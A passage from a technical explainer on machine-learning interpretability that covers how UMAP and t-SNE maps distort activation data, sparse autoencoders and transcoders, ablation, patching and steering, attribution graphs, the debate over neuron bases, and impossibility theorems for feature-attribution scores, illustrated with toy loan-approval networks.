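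They also ran UMAP on data that was already two-dimensional, 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, and used the data itself as the starting layout. A faithful method would have left the points in place, but UMAP squeezed the ring until it was almost a thin line. In the worm data, one type of cell formed a near-line on the UMAP map, although a simpler linear plot showed these cells varying in two dimensions. An analyst who sees thin strands on a map of activations should check whether UMAP may have created them before concluding that the network represents something along a single scale.

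### PCA and t-SNE

That simpler plot came from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and plots each point's position along the two. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original activations, and the weights are the loadings that UMAP lacks. PCA can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it, so points far apart on the plot are also far apart in the original activations.

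Dots that are close together on a PCA plot may be far apart in the original data. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, with every pair of clusters the same distance apart. PCA drew them largely on top of one another. Another method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), separated them neatly but placed some in a ring around the others, even though no cluster in the data is more central than any other.

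t-SNE is older than UMAP and works on similar principles. It gives point j a share of point i's attention,

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−d(i, l)² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every other point l. A setting called perplexity plays the part of n_neighbors. t-SNE averages the shares in both directions, computes similar shares from the distances between dots on the map, and moves the dots until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible. UMAP has no such division by a total, which is one reason why it is fast. In tests by McInnes and colleagues on 70,000 images of digits, UMAP took 87 seconds, and two versions of t-SNE took 292 and 1,450.

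### Why every flat map distorts

If four applications each activate a different learned feature equally strongly, and the features' directions are at right angles to one another, then every pair of applications is equally far apart. A flat map cannot keep these distances equal, because among any four dots in a plane, some three form an angle of at least 90°. If the dots are the corners of a quadrilateral without dents, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one dot lies inside the triangle formed by the others, at least one of the three angles around it is 120° or more. If three dots lie on a line, they form an angle of 180°. The side opposite an angle of 90° or more is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides, so the longest distance on the map is at least 1.41 times the shortest. A square achieves this minimum. For 100 equidistant points, the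 ratio is at least 9, because dots that keep a minimum distance from one another need more area as their number grows.

Preserving which points are neighbours is a weaker requirement than preserving distances, but UMAP usually cannot meet it for large data sets either. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves this for maps in which linked points must be close and unlinked points further apart, even when the two ranges of distance may overlap somewhat. For an overwhelming majority of the possible graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of n, so two or three dimensions are too few when n is large.

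Real data, however, are more orderly than most possible graphs, which are random tangles. Snoeck and colleagues note that chains, loops and tight groups are easy to draw, but they also find that the barrier typically remains in randomly generated graphs with built-in clusters. Their theorems imply that a large map of activations probably contains some errors, but they don't show which dots are in the wrong place or how many.

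### What a t-SNE plot cannot reveal

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE can produce a perfectly clustered plot from data that barely cluster. The paper measures clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means clear separation and a score near 0 means almost none. The paper gives a way to turn any clustered data set into one whose score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original, while t-SNE's set of possible final plots stays exactly the same.

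The proof works because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels and leaves the shares unchanged. For example, suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives new distances of 31.64 and 31.76. These differ by less than half a percent, yet t-SNE treats the two data sets identically.

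Bergam and colleagues also ran experiments in which t-SNE showed false clusters or hid real ones. In one, t-SNE drew two clear clusters from points whose distances from one another were nearly uniform. In another, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, and different small changes produced strikingly different plots. To hide real clusters, they sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall average. With so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. It pulled their dots towards its own in the plot, and the two groups were no longer visible.

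The map can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that no final t-SNE plot can show one point as extremely far from the rest, however far away it is in the data. They tested this on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent ones were outliers in the original data and stayed mostly separate on a PCA plot, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary transactions.

Whether the impostor result counts as an error depends on how clusters are defined. The impostor keeps the order of all distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as before, and someone who defines clusters by shared neighbours could call t-SNE's output correct. Random noise in many dimensions also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores such additions can find groups despite the noise. But an analyst cannot read the gap between two clusters as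 a measure of how different they are.

### What has been shown for UMAP

These theorems concern t-SNE, and Bergam and colleagues report only experiments for UMAP. UMAP drew similar clusters for a real data set and its impostor, though the clusters' positions changed, and it was as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted UMAP's map less than t-SNE's, but adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably.

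UMAP's weight formula implies a result similar to the impostor result. Because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, adding the same amount to every plain distance doesn't change any weights, as in the example of the applicant with neighbours at 101 to 104. The layout stage uses only the graph, so the map would also stay the same apart from random variation.

A study of a radio receiver shows how these distortions can affect an analysis of activations. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals, fall into distinct groups. The researchers had simulated the signals, so they knew the physical conditions behind every example, including the signal-to-noise ratio.

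For the layer after the output stage, Tuononen and colleagues ran a clustering program on the activations directly and again after UMAP had reduced them to five dimensions. With UMAP, the program found 1,176 compact clusters that had no clear physical interpretation. Without UMAP, it found 139 clusters that made more sense, including some at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio. They suspect that UMAP tore a continuous range of activations into pieces. This explanation is likely but not established, because the comparison covers only one layer and one choice of settings, and nobody knows the correct number of clusters.

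Two-dimensional UMAP maps of the same network were more informative. When the researchers coloured each dot by its signal-to-noise ratio, the colours changed smoothly along a continuous band. This fits the behaviour of conventional receivers, which adjust gradually as a signal gets noisier. The maps helped because the researchers could compare them with a known physical quantity, whereas the only evidence for the 1,176 clusters was their compactness.

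### Checking a map against the original data

*Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* describes three direct measures of how much a map distorts the data. The first is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still its nearest neighbours on the map. The second is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. The third is whether the categories closest to a given category are still closest on the map. These measures can disagree, because a map may keep neighbours together while distorting large distances. In a dataset of more than 1.3 million mouse brain cells, *scBubbletree* found that pairs of cells the same distance apart on a UMAP or t-SNE map could have a wide range of distances in a 20-dimensional version of the data.

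An analyst cannot tell from an overall score which part of the map to distrust. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that displays the distortion on the plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes how to detect unreliable maps and choose better settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

Running UMAP several times shows which clusters depend on chance. The method is partly random, so its maps differ from run to run, and a cluster that appears in only some of them is poor evidence of a real group. McInnes and colleagues found UMAP more stable than t-SNE when they mapped random subsets of a million cells and aligned the results with the full map. But comparing runs won't reveal an error that UMAP makes every time, such as shrinking a ring to a line. To find such errors, the analyst has to compare distances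 between the original activations and check whether a clustering method applied to them finds the same groups.

Newer methods try to prevent these errors. Coda and colleagues find clusters in the original data first, map each one separately and then position the maps, so the analyst knows which step produced which feature of the plot. *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the distances before drawing the map. It gives every link in the neighbour graph a curvature, which is 1 when the two points it joins have the same neighbours and falls to −2 when only that link connects their neighbourhoods. Links with low curvature often bridge separate groups, so EmbedOR lengthens them. A link with curvature 0 counts as twice its length, and the factor grows without limit as the curvature approaches −2.

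Saidi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, EmbedOR's distances stay bounded within a connected group and exceed a minimum between groups. This extends an earlier guarantee for t-SNE to many more shapes of data, but the proof assumes evenly sampled groups and a simpler rule for linking points than the experiments use. In the experiments, EmbedOR was much less likely than UMAP or t-SNE to break up continuous regions. For someone who already has a UMAP map, it may be more practical to use EmbedOR's distances to mark suspicious breaks in that map.

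### What a map is good for

Biologists disagree about whether such maps are worth making. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps hinder exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, accept that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. Lause and colleagues measured whether neighbours and known classes stayed together, and found that the maps contain biologically relevant information. Both sides can be right, because a map that is useless for comparing distances may still put most cells of one type in the same place.

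The most defensible use of a map is to find things worth checking. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by UMAP's co-inventor Leland McInnes, recommends using maps to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. It also reports that maps have exposed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and incorrect labels. At the bank, an analyst could colour each dot by whether the applicant repaid the loan, then look up the records of any "repaid" dot surrounded by defaults. Maps can also reveal outliers, but given the fraud example, an analyst who sees none should not conclude that there are none.

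The dots can also stand for learned features instead of applications. A researcher with a dictionary of thousands of features could plot their directions and look near an interesting feature for related concepts. However, direction vectors of equal length at right angles to one another are all the same distance apart, and UMAP and t-SNE are least stable when points are nearly equidistant, so the arrangement of unrelated features on such a map is not very reliable.

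### Visible structure that the output ignores

Even a map without distortion would not explain a decision. Network A, the small loan model, has only two hidden units, h and k, so a flat plot can show its activations exactly. The output depends only on h, but the refused applicants still appear in two places on the plot because they differ in k, which records a steady income.

Rescaling activations can exaggerate differences in the plot that don't affect decisions and hide ones that do. If we multiply k by ten, no decision changes, because its output weight is zero. But the plot now shows two groups far apart, one with a steady income and one without, and the first contains both approved and refused applicants. If we instead divide h by 100 and multiply its output weight by 100, every decision again stays the same, but the approved applicants now sit almost on top of the refused ones who have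 a steady income.

Colouring the dots by the network's decision would not reveal the mistake, because every approved applicant has a high k, which would make k look relevant. Setting k to zero and recomputing the output would show that k does not affect the decision.

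## How learned features are extracted and tested by intervention

Setting k to zero is an obvious test in network A, which has only two hidden units. A language model has thousands of neurons in each layer, so researchers first have to decide what to switch off. They usually extract a set of learned features, hypothesize what each one represents, and then change that feature while the model runs to see how this affects the model.

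### Why a single neuron may mix concepts

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

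Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things with no obvious connection. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues use the term only if changing the neuron also affects how the model treats both concepts.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose two neurons in a larger loan network have to represent three concepts. Unstable earnings produce the activations (1, 0), a recent move produces (0, 1) and seasonal work produces (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron responds to both recent moves and seasonal work, but the two activations together still identify the concept as long as only one of the three is present. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for a very large number of directions that are almost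 at right angles to one another and therefore interfere less.

Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for all its concepts, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition. They add that methods designed to undo superposition can find interpretable learned features in a layer without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions like the three in this example. Let a be the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder calculates how strongly each learned feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

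c = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D c + b′ = b′ + Σ cᵢdᵢ

E and D are tables of weights, b and b′ are constants, cᵢ is the strength of learned feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. The dictionary has more entries than a has numbers, commonly four to eight times as many for the middle layers of a model. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|.

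The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the penalty's weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an SAE with no penalty could reproduce the activations without separating them into meaningful parts.

When two descriptions fit equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean seasonal work at strength 1, or unstable earnings at 0.6 plus a recent move at 0.8. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours the first. If this applicant has somewhat unstable earnings, moved recently and does no seasonal work, the SAE's description is wrong, and nothing in these activations would reveal the mistake. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating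 an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features.

The penalty adds up strengths instead of counting active learned features because a count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so training by gradients could not reduce it. Training could, however, halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes learned features look weaker than they are. If only one is active, with true strength s, the SAE assigns it the strength c that minimises (s − c)² + λc, which is c = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5, and any strength below 0.5 becomes 0.

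Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, with k usually between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each learned feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues find no design that is best in every setting. They also report that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful in later tasks.

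The dictionary of learned features can itself have faults. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the learned features may almost never activate. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their learned features, though common and clear ones tend to recur. Sparsity can also leave gaps in a learned feature that otherwise looks reliable. For example, a learned feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate one for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Activating one learned feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, but anyone who uses the general one to detect words that start with S will miss "short".

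### Labels are hypotheses

The usual way to label a learned feature is to run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages that activate the feature most, and summarise what they have in common. Another method calculates which words the feature's direction makes more likely. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a top passage describes how cooking changes starch, and the promoted words include "food", "Foods" and "products". The two methods agree here, but they can disagree, because the text that activates a feature can differ from the words it promotes. Shu and colleagues report that labels based on outputs are more promising for controlling a model's text.

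Top passages come from one collection of text and show only the strongest activations, so they can leave out a feature's other uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. One of the learned features the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" activates more strongly on the word "synergy". It may still help the model complete this sentence, but a label based on its top passages would not mention basketball. The researchers sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human ones more reliable.

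Even a perfect description of what activates a unit can leave out its role, as the idle unit k in network A shows. Barez and colleagues propose three tests of a label:

- **Necessity:** does removing the learned feature remove the concept from the model's responses?
- **Sufficiency:** does activating it alone produce the behaviour?
- **Specificity:** does the effect match the label, without affecting other concepts?

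Each of these requires an intervention.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose y(a) is the model's output when the activations at one place are a, with all later layers recomputed. The three standard interventions replace a with a different value, a′:

| Intervention | New activations |
|---|---|
| Ablating learned feature i | a′ = a − cᵢdᵢ |
| Patching | a′ = the activations from a run on another input |
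| Steering | a′ = a + αv |

The effect of an ablation or a patch is y(a) − y(a′). The ablation formula removes only the chosen learned feature and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Ablating a single neuron means setting its activation to zero or to its average. Patching can also replace just part of the activations, such as one neuron or the signal that one component sends to another. In steering, v is a direction and α is its strength. The direction can come from an SAE or from the difference between average activations on two sets of inputs, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers.

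Here is what happens to the approved applicant, (1, 1), in the two small loan networks:

| Intervention | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set h to its average over the four kinds of applicant, 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Patch in h from the (0, 0) run | 0 | 2 |
| Set k to 0 | 1 | (no such unit) |

Ablating h reverses A's decision but leaves B's unchanged, so this experiment distinguishes the two networks. Ablating k confirms that A ignores k. The result for B does not hold for every applicant, because B depends on h when an applicant meets neither condition.

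The measured effect also depends on the replacement value, much as SHAP values depend on the baseline. Replacing h in A with zero lowers the output by 1, and replacing it with the average lowers it by 3/4.

With the patch, B outputs 2, which it never does for any of the four kinds of applicant. Patching has created an internal state that no application could produce, even if the entries could be any real numbers. For h to be 1, the two entries must sum to 0, but the signal that bypasses h comes from a run in which they sum to 2. Patching correctly measures that h adds 1 to the output, but a researcher who concluded that h indicates a good applicant would be wrong, because h activates only for applicants who meet neither condition.

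Steering can cause the same mistake. Both networks refuse an applicant with a steady income but no clean record. Adding 1 to h raises the output from 0 to 1 in both, even though h detects opposite kinds of applicant in the two networks. So steering shows how changing the activation along a direction affects the output, which may differ from what the direction represents in normal use.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary learned features may not behave this way. Still, the results show that successful steering at one strength is weak evidence that a direction stands for one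 concept.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Ablating every learned feature separately would take one run of the later layers for each. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. If ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, a Taylor expansion gives

y(a) − y(a − cᵢdᵢ) = cᵢ(dᵢ · ∇y) − ½cᵢ²(dᵢᵀHdᵢ) + …

where H holds the second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Gradient attribution keeps only the first term: the learned feature's activation, times its direction, times the gradient. It is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation. One backward pass through the model supplies ∇y, and each learned feature then needs only a multiplication.

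The estimate is exact for the hidden units of the loan networks because the networks' outputs depend linearly on these units. At (1, 1), A's h has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 1, the same as the drop that ablation produced. The estimate is 0 for both A's k, which has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0, and B's h, which has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 1.

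A similar formula estimates the effect of patching by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the original and replacement activations. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection between a model's components with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas direct patching needs a separate run for each connection.

The estimate can be wrong when the change is large. For an applicant who meets neither condition, the sum that enters A's ReLU is −1. Patching in the sum from the approved applicant, which is 1, raises the output from 0 to 1. But the ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated change is 0. Averaging the gradient between −1 and 1 fixes this. The gradient is 0 for half the distance and 1 for the other half, so its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. This takes more computation, and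 the result is still a prediction rather than a measurement of the intervention's effect.

### Transcoders follow the computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model calculated them. That calculation is hard to trace through an MLP, because an SAE's learned feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with transcoders, which have the same encoder-decoder structure as SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each of a transcoder's learned features therefore links a pattern in the MLP's input to a contribution to its output, with only one nonlinearity between them.

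Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten. Cross-layer transcoders are large because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 GPU-hours to train a full set for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

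A replacement model keeps the original model's attention but uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output. The largest one built for an 18-layer language model had ten million learned features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

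To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the attention weights between tokens in the original run, along with the factors that rescale the activations, and hold both fixed. At each layer, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

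### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrived at its output. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active learned features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from source s to target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, these values simply add up. The sum of the edges into a learned feature is the number that it compares with its threshold.

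The loan networks illustrate this without a transcoder. For the approved applicant in network A, income and record each have an edge of 1 into h. Their sum minus the constant 1 gives h a value of 1. The edge from h to the output is 1, and the edge from k is 1 × 0 = 0. In network B, the two entries each have an edge of 1 directly to the output, and the edge from h is 0. The two networks therefore have different graphs.

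Real graphs are much larger and can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes that most influence the output. Default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group the remaining learned features by hand, for example by combining three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

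An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it can show that an unexplained part of the computation affected the answer, but not what produced that part. These parts can be large, since the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The graph also does not show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the method holds fixed. They also held attention fixed in their perturbation experiments, so those experiments could not expose this kind of mistake.

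Merging layers can also hide steps. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed learned features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through successive layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps. Its graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model does reinforce these features layer by layer.

For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them in the original model. The influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the first was ablated. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably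 over further layers. A single edge therefore predicts an experiment's result reasonably well, but the intermediate steps in a long chain of edges need to be checked.

### The dispute over neurons

SAEs and transcoders are worth training only if neurons are a poor unit of explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that their cross-layer transcoders clearly beat neurons on interpretability measures, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero. But several researchers argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early.

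In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reinterpreted the evidence that had made superposition popular. Cammarata had helped find the original example, in which an image model seemed to store a car concept across unrelated dog neurons, but now considers this a misreading because no later neuron uses that combination. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

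Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% more have two related functions. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Cammarata also says the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one concept that expanded, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

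Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the name "John" (John the Ripper and John the Evangelist). An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This weakens the older argument based on inputs, though it depends on how well they can read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which translates activations into words using averaged gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt this average, and offer an improved version.

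Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons matter at once by ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLPs, or "experts", of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

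*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If this trend continues, a complete explanation of one prediction could become too long for anyone to read, even if individual neurons remain readable.

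The two sides may also be right about different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. This is plausible because an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role that individual numbers in the residual stream don't have. An SAE could then be useful for the residual stream but unnecessary for the MLPs.

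*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, questions whether neuron descriptions that work on ordinary text will also work in the unexpected situations that motivate much of this research. The same doubt applies to SAEs and transcoders, which also have to reconstruct activations unlike those in their training data.

Ablating a neuron involves no reconstruction error and no choice of dictionary, because the neuron is already part of the network. But a single neuron may be too small a unit to intervene on. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of them related to that fact. A researcher who ablates them one at a time may see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

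## Mathematical proofs about what explanations can determine

Ablating several neurons together can correct a misleading result from ablating them one at a time, but other limits remain no matter how carefully an explanation is computed. To find these limits, theorists ask whether two models can receive the same explanation and still differ in the way the user cares about. If they can, the user can't tell from the explanation alone which model they have. Similarly, t-SNE can produce the same plot for clustered and barely clustered data.

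### Three models with the same score

Suppose a bank's model has a single input x, income on a scale from 0 to 10, and past applicants' incomes spread evenly over that range. An applicant with an income of 5 wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise the model's output. The bank could be using any of these models:

| Behaviour near 5 | Output for x below 4 | Output for x from 4 to 6 | Output for x above 6 |
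|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | x − 5 | 1 − 1.25(x − 6) |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | −1.25(x − 6) |
| Falling | 1 | 5 − x | −1 − 1.25(x − 6) |

All three models output 0 for this applicant and average −1 over all incomes, so SHAP gives income a score of 1 in each case. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model, make no difference under the second and hurt them under the third.

This is possible because the slope above 6 affects the average output, and therefore the score, without affecting the behaviour near 5. The score is −0.8 times that slope, so some slope will give any chosen score, whatever the behaviour near 5.

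### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such models exist for every input and every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

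Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. When a model has only one feature, completeness determines its score, so Integrated Gradients would also give income a score of 1 in the three models if it averaged over the same applicants.

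The theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees the scores and chooses between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one input moves by up to some distance δ. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both on whichever model gives the user the worst result, and prove that

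specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The three income models show why. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 rejects "rising" with probability r. The rising and falling models both get a score of 1, so this probability is the same for both. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r. Someone who ignored the score and rejected "rising" at random with probability r would do equally well.

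The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, like the incomes above 6. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight lines elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Linear models are not flexible enough, and their scores do reveal the slope unless the input equals its baseline average. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

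### How often the scores mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over very simple models, because a theorem about the worst model doesn't show how often users will meet a bad one. These models have the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The user wants to know whether f rises or falls at x = 1.

If n = 2 and the baseline averages of x and x² are 0 and 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.6 even though the output is increasing at x = 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is in about 30% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues put the rate of disagreement between 1/4 and 1/2 for every n of at least 2, if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

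The proof also takes the baseline average of x to be 0, a condition that the proposition omits. This condition matters because the signs disagree in only about 2% of draws if n = 2 and the baseline is always 0.8. The result therefore shows that even simple curves can produce the wrong sign, but it does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

Experiments with trained networks are better evidence of what happens in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test examples, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. These outputs gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the input raises the output on average, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that input. They then tried to answer the same questions from attribution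 scores, using 40 different cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three methods that describe the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

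The networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the failures do not depend on specially constructed models. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods, because the questions concerned single pixels, and a small change to one pixel probably has little effect on an image classifier. The researchers also had to approximate SHAP for images by blocking out groups of pixels.

### Asking the model directly

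SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare an input with a baseline that may be far from it, which helps explain why they do badly on questions about small changes. People still use them to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival estimate.

Gradients work well when the change in the input is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, within a sufficiently small neighbourhood, gradients perfectly distinguish models whose output barely responds to an input from those whose output responds at least twice as much. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on this task. Gradients also fail over larger distances. For example, the rising income model has a slope of 1 at 5, but its output at 10 is −4.

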